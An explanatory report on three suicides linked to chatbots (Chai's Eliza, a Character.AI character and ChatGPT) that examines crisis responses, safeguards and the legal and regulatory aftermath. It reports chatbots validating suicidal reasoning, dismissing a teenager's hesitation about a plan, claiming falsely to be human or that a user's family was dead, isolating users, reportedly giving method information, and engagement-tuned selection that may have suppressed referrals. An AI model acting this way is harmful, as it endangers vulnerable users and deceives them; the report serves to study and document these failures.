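# Chatbot crisis responses over long relationships: the Chai, Character.AI and Raine suicide cases

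## The three cases and what their records can show

Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour in the United States, and the Find A Helpline directory lists crisis lines in other countries.

Some people confide in chatbots about loneliness, illness or despair, and three deaths drew public attention to this use. A Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide in early 2023 after six weeks of exchanges with a character on the app Chai. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, died in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, about seven months after he began to use OpenAI's ChatGPT. Chai and Character.AI offer companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or fictional character. ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, but Raine came to confide in it too.

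All three users disclosed suicidal thoughts during a long exchange, meaning many messages between one user and one chatbot, within one conversation or across several. A chatbot's crisis response is everything it produces after such a disclosure, whether sympathy, a telephone number or something harmful. The families believe that these responses contributed to the deaths. No suicide has a single cause, and the Belgian man's widow described two years of growing anxiety about the climate, most of it before he started using the app. The records are better evidence of what the chatbots said, and whether their replies became less safe as the messages accumulated, than of what caused the deaths.

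Even the basic facts come from sources of uneven quality. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), a Belgian newspaper's interview with the widow, calls the man Pierre to protect his children. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* summarises the complaint of Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025), Adam Raine's parents brought seven claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Adam first used ChatGPT in September 2024, for schoolwork, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

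| | "Pierre" | Sewell Setzer III | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Thirties | 14 | 16 |
| App and model | Chai, character "Eliza"; GPT-J | Character.AI, character "Dany"; the company's own model | ChatGPT; GPT-4o |
| Length of use | About six weeks | About ten months, from April 2023 | About seven months, from September 2024 |
| Death | Early 2023; exact date withheld | February 2024 | April 2025 |
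| Source of the transcript | Logs on his devices, which La Libre saw and excerpted | Screenshots in his mother's complaint | Excerpts in his parents' complaint; OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal |
| Legal outcome so far | No lawsuit in La Libre's report | Settlement in principle, January 2026, with no admission of liability | Unresolved; coordinated since February 2026 with other suits against OpenAI |

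The model names in the table are somewhat uncertain. La Libre reported that Eliza used ChatGPT technology, whereas The Brussels Times named GPT-J, an open-source model from the research group EleutherAI. For Raine, the name GPT-4o comes from the plaintiffs' side. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes the coordinated suits as arising from that model.

### How a chatbot produces a crisis response

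A language model builds a reply one fragment (a short word or part of one) at a time. The app first gives the model a block of text containing the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's newest message. The model computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, and the software picks a likely one and adds it to the block. These steps repeat until the reply is complete. The process does not require a separate routine for suicide. A crisis line's number appears in a reply either because training made it a probable continuation or because another part of the app inserted it. Two disclosures in identical words can draw different replies because everything earlier in the block shifts the probabilities.

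The text that a model can take into account when it writes its next reply, called the context window, has a maximum length. A long exchange can outgrow it, and the app then has to drop or condense the oldest messages. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and, several hundred messages later, asks a question that looks harmless. If the disclosure has fallen out of the window, the model has to interpret the question without it. Context can also be lost between separate conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that warning signs in one chat may be missing from the next, where a related request then appears benign.

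Memory partly bridges that gap. The app stores details about a user and carries them into later conversations, typically by placing them in the new context window. Whether this helps in a crisis depends on which details the app keeps, since it may retain a user's name and hobbies but not a disclosure. In a memorandum published with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for several families allege that memory stockpiled intimate details and helped foster psychological dependency. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced short-lived notes on safety-relevant context, which it distinguishes from general memory.

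A model can draw on any earlier text still in its context window, but it can also falsely claim to recall text that is no longer there. Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI specialist who met Pierre's widow, oversimplified this in an interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, when she called Eliza's claim to recall earlier discussions a lie because a chatbot does not remember. Only the full log, together with the app's settings, could establish whether Eliza still had access to those discussions.

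A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a crisis response safe. The deepest layer is training, which makes safe replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer the person towards help. A referral is a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. OpenAI's models refer people with suicidal intent to 988 in the United States and to the Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Because training cannot guarantee a safe reply, a model that usually gives a referral can still omit one.

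Written instructions shape a chatbot's replies in addition to its training. They may include safety rules, but on a companion app much of the text describes a character. De Ketelaere told Lovens that people who made bots on Pierre's platform could choose traits such as jealous, controlling or loving, and could import pieces of human dialogue. Such a description can conflict with a safe crisis response, because a reply that suits a jealous partner is unlikely to send the user to somebody else.

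A moderation classifier is a model, separate from the chatbot, that scores messages or images for risks such as self-harm. It protects users only if a score above a threshold triggers some action, such as blocking a reply or raising an alert. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its classifiers automatically blocked replies that went against safety training. It also admitted that some harmful content had got through, usually because the classifier underrated its severity.

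A pop-up appears in the app's interface, alongside or beneath the model's words. Its text can stay the same however long the conversation runs, but something still has to trigger it. Chai adopted a version after Pierre's death. *Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband’s Suicide* quotes co-founder William Beauchamp on the help text that the app now places beneath unsafe messages. Character.AI later added a notice for adolescents who had spent more than an hour on the platform. OpenAI's announcement of the Trusted Contact feature showed a message headed "Help is available" with details of the 988 line.

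The remaining safeguard is human review, which OpenAI described in August 2025 only for users who planned to harm others. A small team read those users' conversations and could ban accounts or, if a threat was imminent, contact the police. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

### Four changes in the replies

The cases become comparable if one looks in each for the same changes:

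- Referrals drop out. The chatbot recommended outside help earlier, and it now does so less often or not at all although the user is still disclosing suicidal thoughts.
- Validation of suicidal reasoning appears. The replies affirm the user's case for suicide, or a plan for it.
- The chatbot favours secrecy. The replies encourage the user to keep the danger from other people, or help the user to do so.
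- The chatbot gives method information, meaning any content that would help a person carry out a suicide.

Validation is the hardest of these to classify. Affirming that someone feels exhausted or alone is ordinary support, and OpenAI trains its models to do it. It becomes harmful when the chatbot also affirms the conclusion the user draws from that feeling. A single reply can do both, and a reader may not be able to separate them from a short quotation.

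The changes can coexist, and they need not follow the order of the list. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT supplied method information after he disclosed suicidal thoughts in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot also offered crisis resources some of the time, so on this account the referrals had not stopped before the dangerous content began. In the screenshots from Garcia's complaint, as ABA Journal presents them, the chatbot asks Setzer directly whether he is considering suicide, which crisis counsellors also do. But its reply to his answer seemed to the magazine to normalise or even encourage his feelings, so a harmful response closely followed a defensible one.

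In Pierre's case, La Libre found that Eliza agreed with his reasoning almost systematically, and De Ketelaere said the exchange continued after the subject of suicide came up. Neither describes a referral at any stage. If Eliza never gave one, the case is evidence of a missing safeguard more than of one that weakened over time.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

Full logs are the best evidence of what a chatbot told a user, because they preserve the order of the messages and the unremarkable replies as well as the shocking ones. The public has had little access to them. Pierre's family kept his logs private except for what they showed La Libre and De Ketelaere. OpenAI submitted Raine's transcripts under seal in November 2025, according to its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). In a 17 December update, OpenAI added that Raine's family wanted only a select portion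 to stay sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

Even a complete chat log may omit pop-ups, and it doesn't show what the person did or heard away from the screen. It also cannot settle what caused a death. A transcript alone can't establish that Pierre would be alive without Eliza, as his widow is convinced, or that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, as OpenAI maintains a full reading of his chats shows.

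Newspaper excerpts rank next. They have an advantage over a complaint because La Libre's reporter had access to the conversations and was not seeking damages. But the logs reached the paper through a grieving family, and the reporter selected what to print. In the expert commentary published alongside the excerpts, De Ketelaere inferred from exclamation marks and colloquial phrases that someone was using the bot to amuse themselves at Pierre's expense. Her claim is conjecture, because she had herself learned that the platform did not let developers type replies in real time, and a model trained on human writing produces such phrases unaided.

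Plaintiffs' excerpts rank lower because lawyers choose them to win a case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the families' motion for coordination "a partisan presentation" but potentially helpful. The same seems true of the complaints. A verbatim quotation is good evidence that the chatbot produced those words, and OpenAI's public objection to the Raine excerpts was that they were selective and needed context, not that they were false. The lawyers' description of what happened between the quotations is an allegation.

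OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions deserves weight because it was against the company's interest, although it concerned the system in general and not Raine's conversations. OpenAI's court filing, like the complaint, is advocacy. In it, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI drew that count from logs that outsiders could not then check.

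A court's findings of fact after a trial would carry more weight than either side's account, but the rulings so far contain none about these conversations. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's suit proceed on several claims. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she treated the chatbot as a product for the purposes of the suit, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The defendants, Character.AI and Google, then agreed to settle, and Fortune (2026) reported no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit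 linked to teen suicide*.

The Raine case has produced no finding about the chats either. The coordination order of February 2026, which grouped it with eleven other suits, found only that the cases were complex and suitable for joint handling. Raine's father had opposed the grouping, which OpenAI supported. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported after a July hearing that the litigation could last for years. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, counted 33 coordinated suits by December.

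The most serious gap in any set of excerpts is the number of safe replies between the quoted ones. Suppose a complaint quotes ten harmful replies, each to a different disclosure of suicidal thoughts. If the user made twenty such disclosures, the safeguards failed half the time; if the user made two hundred, they failed 5 percent of the time. Even the lower rate may be far too high for a person in danger, but the two rates describe very different systems, and a reader cannot tell from the excerpts alone which rate is correct. Showing that safeguards weakened is harder still, because it requires comparing the failure rates early and late in the relationship, and therefore having every relevant reply from both periods.

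The published totals for Raine do not close this gap. Fortune reports that the boy mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, while OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. All of these numbers could be correct. But the count of mentions includes both sentences that name a suicide crisis line and sentences that validate a plan, and a mention of suicide is not always a disclosure, so the ratio of referrals to mentions is not useful. The totals are also undated, so OpenAI's figure could reflect an even spread across all seven months or a hundred referrals in the winter and almost none in the spring.

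## 2023: the Belgian man and the Chai chatbot

Pierre was a researcher in the health sector whose employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate. His widow, whom La Libre calls Claire, said he lost his enthusiasm after the results of his last publication disappointed him. He set the thesis aside and began reading everything he could find about climate change. Over about two years, the subject became an obsession. He withdrew from his family, stopped believing that people could solve the problem, and placed his hopes in technology, especially artificial intelligence, while also turning to religion.

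About a year earlier, long before he found the app, Claire had pressed him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment. He also consulted a psychiatrist from time to time, so even a simple referral from the chatbot could have pointed him back to a doctor who already knew him.

### Six weeks of messages

Pierre told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot made by an American start-up and told her not to worry. Claire paid little attention at first, then watched him type more and more frantically on his phone and laptop. Her account of the conversations comes from reading the saved copies, which she found only after his death.

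The exchanges began as a reasoned discussion of overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and how new technology might address such crises. De Ketelaere, the AI specialist who met the family, told Lovens that the early exchanges were fairly standard for a chatbot. La Libre read the exchanges itself and reported that Eliza answered every question, never contradicted Pierre and even seemed to push him further into his worries.

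Then the replies became personal, and La Libre quotes them directly. When Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, the chatbot replied that they were dead. When the conversation turned to whether he loved Claire or Eliza more, it told him that he loved Eliza more. A little later it promised to stay with him for good and added a line that romanticised death. The chatbot had earlier mostly agreed with premises that Pierre brought to it, but now it was introducing its own, including a falsehood about his family, and they all tended to separate him from the people around him.

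Claire told La Libre that the relationship later took on a mystical tone, and that Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence. She was summarizing the logs, and the newspaper did not print Pierre's message or the chatbot's answer.

De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) said the chatbot seemed to encourage the sacrifice. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, states outright in *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* that Eliza encouraged the man to die for the health of the planet. According to The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust*, the chatbot wrote the line romanticising death in reply to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. In La Libre's article, that line appears among the claims of attachment, and no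 disclosure precedes it. The published excerpts therefore don't establish that the chatbot proposed the sacrifice or how it responded when Pierre did.

La Libre printed the final conversation word for word. The chatbot asked Pierre about his wish to die and treated it as a given. He told it that he had been suicidal once before, after something he had interpreted as a sign from Eliza. This new disclosure was alarming because it connected an earlier crisis to the chatbot itself. The chatbot responded with more questions and then with affection. In the printed exchange, it never discouraged him or mentioned anyone who could help. This is harmful validation, and it's the best evidence in the case because readers can see both sides of the exchange.

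La Libre gave no dates for these lines. The claim that validation grew over the six weeks is based on the order in which the newspaper presents them and on the impressions of Claire and De Ketelaere, who both say the conversations began ordinarily and then changed. It is unknown whether the change took days or weeks.

Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, objected at the time that the public was concluding too much from limited evidence. In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide* (2023), he wrote that VRT and the magazine Knack had known of the case for weeks before La Libre's story. VRT had asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had earlier psychological problems, might have had a psychosis or took medication that can affect behaviour. It was told that such questions were intrusive and sensational, and it did not take part in the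 interview. Verheyden concluded that the excerpt showed, at most, that the chatbot did not stop Pierre. That seems too lenient, because the chatbot's questions in the final conversation went beyond a failure to intervene. But his objection about causation holds, because nobody outside the family's circle can say how ill Pierre was before he began talking to Eliza. La Libre reported the emergency visit and De Standaard mentioned a history of psychological difficulties, but neither gave a diagnosis.

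### A model tuned to keep people talking

Early coverage named the wrong product. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) made the error in its headline, and on 29 March 2023 the newspaper corrected the text to withdraw the statement that OpenAI had developed the technology. The error persisted after the correction. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), a partly machine-written entry in an incident monitor, names GPT-J in its summary but then calls the system "ChatGPT-based". Chai's founders told the magazine Vice that their model was originally based on GPT-J. Eliza lacked whatever safety training OpenAI had given ChatGPT.

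Chai's changes to GPT-J are unusually well documented because the company published its method in the month the story broke. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) described a system whose only stated aim was to make chatbots engaging enough that users would stay longer and come back.

The first step was fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on text chosen for a purpose. Chai used a version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, trained on novels and other literature because standard conversational text had led to bland replies. This may explain some of Eliza's tone, since fiction often features jealous lovers and grand sacrifices.

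Next, Chai trained a second, much smaller model, called a reward model, to score replies. Chai took the training labels from users' behaviour, which was cheaper than paying people to judge each reply. In the version that brought the most users back, a reply counted as good if the user went on to send at least two more messages and did not press the button that requests a different answer. The reward model learned to estimate how likely that was from the reply and the recent conversation. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies, and the app showed the highest-scoring one.

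Chai measured the effect by giving some users a chatbot with the reward model and others the same chatbot without it. After thirty days, the share of users still active was about 30 percent higher with the best-performing version than in the comparison group. In other experiments, the company reported that average conversation length rose by up to 70 percent. Chai judged success by conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention, none of which measures whether a conversation did the user any good.

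This selection could filter out a crisis response. One of the four candidates might urge the user to ring a doctor. If past users tended to stop chatting after such replies, the reward model would have learned to give those replies low scores, and the app would show one of the other three. The reward model would also favour agreement wherever agreement kept people typing. Irvine and colleagues did not test messages about suicide, so both points are inferences from the design.

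In most of the later experiments, the reward model also read only the last 256 tokens (text fragments) of the conversation, or roughly 200 English words. Doubling that amount did not lengthen conversations, so by its own measure the company had no reason to include more. A disclosure from earlier in the evening could easily have been missing from the text used to select the chatbot's reply.

It is uncertain whether Pierre's replies came through this exact system, because Chai was running experiments on different groups of users and no one has published the settings behind his conversations. It is also unclear which version of Eliza he talked to. According to Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), Eliza was the name of the app's default chatbot, but a search for the name also brought up several user-made versions with different personalities. Users who built a character could write its first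 message, list facts for it to remember and add a prompt that shaped new conversations. Chai did not dispute the general direction of its tuning. Co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, since "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

The company also stood to earn more from longer conversations. De Standaard found that the app allowed 70 free messages a day and kept pressing users to subscribe for 14 euros a month.

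### No referral to lose

De Standaard's reporters tested the app before Chai changed it. They created a character, posed as a depressed person and described negative feelings. The chatbot tried to cheer them up a few times, then moments later encouraged suicide. The app raised no alarm and did not suggest contacting a specialised service, either in this conversation or in their earlier ones about suicide. The only filter they described was for sexually explicit content, and users could turn it off.

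The test is limited because the reporters built their own character, steered the conversation, and published one exchange out of an unstated number. But the harmful reply came within a short conversation with a newly created character. This shows, as Pierre's logs cannot, that the crisis response on this app could fail without a long relationship.

Several other accounts agree that nothing in the app directed Pierre to help. De Ketelaere said the chatbot should have stopped or warned him at the first mention of suicide. Belga News Agency, summarising La Libre's reporting, wrote that he shared his suicidal thoughts with the chatbot and that it did not try to dissuade him. Chai's other co-founder, William Beauchamp, told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" to build a crisis feature after hearing about the death, which implies that the app had none before then. The full logs could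 contain a reply that recommended a doctor, but no one who has read them has mentioned one.

This evidence suggests the app had no referral feature while Pierre was using it. His case therefore shows the chatbot becoming more validating over a long exchange, with no safeguard that could have weakened.

The other two changes, secrecy and method information, barely appear in the published material. Pierre told his wife about the chatbot at the start, and La Libre quotes no reply that urged him to hide anything. But Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told the newspaper Le Soir that the conversation history led to concrete exchanges about the nature and manner of suicide, in remarks that Vice repeated. La Libre's excerpts contain no instructions from the chatbot, so Dewitte's description remains unconfirmed.

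### The warning and what it left in place

De Standaard sent Rialan a screenshot of its test at the end of the week before La Libre's story appeared. He replied that the bots "are meant to be friends", that Chai had never intended to harm people and that a very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a screenshot as proof that the app had been showing a warning since Monday, 27 March, whenever a user mentioned suicide. La Libre published the next day. Chai told the newspaper that the warning would encourage people with suicidal thoughts to seek help.

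Beauchamp compared the feature to the help text that Twitter and Instagram display. He sent Vice an image in which a user asked a character what it thought of suicide and received details for a crisis line. Vice then tried the app and still received information about methods when it explicitly asked for help with suicide.

The help text doesn't change the model that writes the replies, so a user can receive a crisis number and dangerous content on the same screen. Vice tested the chatbot with a direct request rather than weeks of conversation like Pierre's, and did not say how many attempts it made. The test still shows that the new feature had not made the model safe.

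Chai's next publications, which described the company's own work, treated safety partly as a commercial question. In April 2023, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) reported from trials on the platform that some moderation could raise user retention, while heavy-handed moderation seemed to lower it. This finding could help persuade companies to moderate their chatbots, but retention is a poor measure of a crisis response, because the right reply to a person in danger may end the conversation. In June the company set out three principles in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023): safeguarding content, keeping the system stable and robust, and making its operation transparent and traceable.

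### Belgium's response and Australia's findings

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, had spoken with the family the week before the story appeared. He called the death a serious precedent and said that content publishers could not use an algorithm to escape their own responsibility, according to The Brussels Times. La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023) reported that he had set up a working group to propose changes to the draft AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and wanted it to assign a higher level of risk to certain applications. De Ketelaere had asked for something similar because she understood that the draft placed chatbots in an acceptable-risk category.

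No inquiry into the Belgian man's death has come to light, nor has a lawsuit over it. In August 2026 the AI Incident Database entry still listed only seven press reports, all from 2023. The family may have taken private steps, given how carefully it guarded its anonymity. But no court has examined the chat logs, and Chai has not had to answer questions about them under oath.

The closest thing to an official examination of Chai's safeguards came from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, and concerned children's safety on the app in general. In October 2025, eSafety required Chai and three other companion services to explain their practices between July and September of that year. It published the first results on 23 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research*, 2026). According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency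 notices on AI companion apps*, Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages. When it flagged a message as inappropriate, it switched to a different model, trained to reply that the text was inappropriate. A user in crisis whose message was flagged might therefore have received that reply without being directed to support.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the March 2023 warning. Chai may have dropped the feature, or the feature may have worked so narrowly that the company did not count it. eSafety did not explain the discrepancy. The finding is stronger evidence than the press tests in one respect, because it rests on the company's own answers to a regulator, but it does not measure how often the chatbots gave harmful replies.

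In the same answers, Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5 staff responsible for trust and safety, including engineers who spent at most 40 percent of their time on it. Chai tested its models for weaknesses before release, but eSafety found that it did not check the output of all the relevant models. Chai told the regulator that it was introducing a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm, and that it had stopped offering free access in Australia from 8 March 2026. According to eSafety, Australian codes that took effect that month require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information.

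## 2024: Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Like Chai, Character.AI let people talk to named characters, many of them written by other users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, engineers who had built chatbots at Google, founded the company in November 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. Setzer's conversations are better documented than Pierre's because his mother sued. Her original complaint, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), describes his ten months on the app in detail, but it is only one side's account.

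### April 2023 to February 2024

Setzer started using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. At the time, app stores listed it as suitable for children aged 12 and over. Garcia says that by May or June he was spending much more time alone in his bedroom and had left his school's junior varsity basketball team. By August he was often tired and had lost interest in his classes. The school cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep. Late in the year he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version, using a card meant for snacks.

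Setzer's parents found him a therapist, whom he saw five times in November and December 2023. The therapist, who didn't know about the chatbot, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and advised him to spend less time on social media. So Setzer, like Pierre, already knew a professional he could have been referred back to.

Garcia alleges that the app caused this decline. The order of events is consistent with her claim, but also with Setzer turning to the app more as other troubles grew. A complaint isn't enough to establish which happened.

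Setzer talked to many characters, including a teacher and several that offered mental health support, but most came from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*. He became attached to one of them, Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. Some of the conversations were sexual, although Garcia says he had mentioned his age in his chats. In his journal, he listed his experiences with Dany among the things he was grateful for. In another, undated entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without her and that they both became depressed when they were apart.

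On 23 February 2024, Setzer's parents took away his phone until the end of the school year after he got into trouble at school. He wrote that day that he couldn't stop thinking about Dany. Garcia learned after his death that he had tried to reach the app on other devices. On 28 February he found the phone and wrote to the character again, and he died that evening.

### What the character replied

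Four exchanges in the court papers relate to suicide. Garcia's lawyers give only a year for one and date another to the day of Setzer's death. The other two are undated, so their order in the middle of the table is arbitrary.

| Date | What Setzer wrote | What the character replied |
|---|---|---|
| Some time in 2023 | Repeated statements that he wanted to take his life | Disregarded them and made the conversation sexual |
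| Unknown | Suicidal thoughts, then doubts about a plan | Kept returning to the subject, asked about a plan and dismissed his doubts |
| Unknown | A promise to stay alive for the character's sake | Promised not to hurt itself either, then asked him to be faithful |
| 28 February 2024 | A statement that he was returning to the character, with no mention of death | Answered with affection and encouraged him |

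Only the promise to stay alive shows the character's influence working against suicide. *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the order that later let the suit proceed, reprints the exchange from Garcia's amended complaint. It begins when Setzer agrees not to do something, "just for you", and asks the character not to hurt itself either. The character had probably just asked him not to harm himself, but the excerpt starts too late to show this. The character made the same promise, then asked him to stay loyal and to ignore other women's romantic interest.

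The clearest encouragement came after the character asked Setzer whether he had a plan. A crisis counsellor might ask the same question, but would use the answer to decide how urgently the person needs help. Setzer answered that he was considering something but was unsure about it. According to *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the character replied that his doubt was no reason to hold back. This was harmful validation, because a safe reply would have supported his hesitation.

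Garcia's lawyers also object that the character raised the subject of suicide "over and over", which they attribute to programming meant to make the bot seem human. A simpler explanation is that a disclosure still in the context window makes further text about suicide more probable. Returning to the subject isn't necessarily harmful, since a worried friend might do the same. The harm depends on whether the question leads towards help.

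The 2023 conversation was a different kind of failure. According to Garcia, the character did not respond to a boy who had said several times that he wanted to die, though it did not argue for suicide.

### Decline, inconsistency or a missed signal

Nothing released so far suggests that the character's replies became less safe over the ten months, because the published messages don't show an earlier period when they were safer. The only conversation that the lawyers date to 2023 already contains a serious failure, and none of the four exchanges includes a referral. A full log might show safer early replies that the lawyers left out.

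Inconsistency describes the messages better. The character accepted Setzer's promise to stay alive in one conversation and dismissed his hesitation about dying in another. The replies got worse if the promise came first and improved if it came second, but either way Setzer could not rely on the character to discourage him from suicide.

The lawyers' own tests of the app, which they say took about two hours, show that a character's responses can also vary without a long relationship. They created a character called Clean Talker and instructed it never to curse. In one conversation it listed curse words immediately, while in a new one it was reluctant at first, then supplied some.

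A short test conversation from June 2024 comes closer to Setzer's situation. A user who had identified as a minor said they no longer wanted to be here. The character expressed worry that something bad might happen, then invited the user to join it in its own reality. Setzer's aunt also tried the app after his death and, according to the complaint, had the same experience as he did in the 2023 conversation. These tests show that the app could fail within minutes, but they don't show how common such replies were, because the testers were looking for failures and had a lawsuit to support.

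The chatbot may also have failed to recognise indirect language in the last exchange. Setzer's message did not mention death, so a filter that searched for words such as "suicide" would not have flagged it. Taken alone, the message reads like a line from a romance. The reply would be much harder to excuse if his earlier disclosures were still in the context window, but nobody has published what information the model had available that evening. Even those disclosures might not have made his meaning clear, because in the exchange about staying alive he had said he would keep living to get back to the character.

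In September 2025 the family's lawyers told the court that Setzer had sent the character another message minutes before he died, and they called it the most significant evidence so far. The public copy of their filing blacks out the words. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that month that her lawyers had reviewed his final statements but that she was not allowed to see them because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. If the hidden message refers openly to suicide, the chatbot received an explicit disclosure, and the vagueness of the published lines does little to explain its response.

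### How role-play changes a crisis response

On Character.AI, the model plays a character whose creator has given it a name, a description, a greeting and a definition of how it should talk and act. Users can also write personas for themselves, and Setzer had several with names from the same fantasy world. The model then has to continue a story between two invented characters, and the user behind one of them may be in danger.

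In that story, any concern about suicide has to come from the character. Daenerys Targaryen can plead with someone she loves, but she lives in a fantasy world and has no reason to know about the 988 crisis line or a therapist in Florida. A referral would interrupt the fiction, so a model that has learned to stay in character will tend to respond with a plea, whereas ChatGPT might give a phone number when it isn't playing a character.

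A plea may still help. Setzer promised to stay alive because the character mattered to him, and perhaps that promise protected him for a time. But it made his safety depend on a relationship with a chatbot, which his parents could end by taking away his phone, without knowing what it meant to him. The character then asked for his loyalty, which also discouraged him from forming a romantic relationship with a real person. A referral instead brings in someone else.

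Role-play also makes a disclosure of suicidal thoughts harder to identify. Characters in fantasy stories often talk about dying, and a user who writes as a persona may be developing the plot or describing his own life. Some fictional talk of suicide has a legitimate purpose. Shazeer told The Washington Post, in remarks that Garcia's complaint repeats, that someone training a therapist would want a bot that acts suicidal. An app that stopped the story at every mention of death would frustrate many people who were in no danger. This is a fair argument against a crude filter, but a weaker one for having no crisis safeguard on an app open to 12-year-olds.

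Some characters denied being fictional. The lawyers' test user, registered as a 13-year-old, asked a character called Mental Health Helper whether it was a real doctor. It replied that it was a real person and not a bot. A child who believes that may see no reason to look for other help. Setzer had talked to at least two mental health characters. It would be useful to compare those conversations with the ones he had with Dany, because a mental health character could recommend a real clinician without stepping out of its role. Garcia did not have access to all of his conversations with the mental health characters.

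The lawyers created three test characters and concluded from their behavior that the company's training had more influence than the user's description. One character's definition stated that she would never kiss anyone, but she kissed the test user after a few exchanges. Another was supposed to refuse to tell stories but told one on request. Blaming the people who wrote the characters would therefore be too simple. Three characters are a small sample, but the result also matters for safety. If the model doesn't follow a written instruction not to kiss, it may also not follow one to recommend a crisis line. A dependable safeguard would have to work outside the character, for instance in the app's interface.

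### No sign of a crisis pop-up before October 2024

Nothing in the public record indicates that Setzer ever saw such a safeguard. Garcia told the senators that the platform had no mechanism to protect him or to notify an adult, and that the chatbot never told him it wasn't human or that he needed to talk to a person who could help. Her complaint alleges that the company offered no help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The timing of Character.AI's announcement supports this narrower claim. The company announced a crisis pop-up in October 2024, as the suit became public and almost eight months after his death, and described it as a recent addition.

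The app had a line of small print reminding users that everything characters say is made up. The lawyers argue that users could easily miss it and that characters contradicted it by claiming to be real. The small print also didn't include where to find help.

Character.AI was able to interrupt a role-play with a warning within months of Setzer's death in February 2024. In the lawyers' tests that August, a notice that the character's reply had broken the guidelines appeared eight times, each time for a sexual reply. The tests don't establish which filters were running when Setzer died.

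The new pop-up gave the details of the national crisis line when a user typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. The October announcement also included changes to the model for users under 18 to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely, a clearer reminder that the characters were not real people, and a notice after an hour of continuous use.

In December 2024 Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers, with stricter limits on romantic content. It described classifiers that checked both users' messages and the model's replies, promised parental controls for early 2025, and added warnings to characters that presented themselves as therapists or doctors. It restricted minors' conversations with characters altogether only nearly a year later.

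Had the pop-up been in place, its phrase trigger should have caught Setzer's repeated statements in 2023 that he wanted to take his life. It would probably have missed the published lines from 28 February, which contained no such phrase. Like Chai's help text, the pop-up also left the character's own words unchanged. The separate model for teenagers could in principle make those words safer, but the announcement doesn't establish how the model responds when a user discloses suicidal thoughts.

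### The company's defence

CBS News reported that Character.AI called the death tragic, expressed sympathy for the family and said it took users' safety very seriously. Google said it had played no part in developing the app. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology in August 2024, in the deal that also brought Shazeer and De Freitas back, but said in October that it had not yet used the technology.

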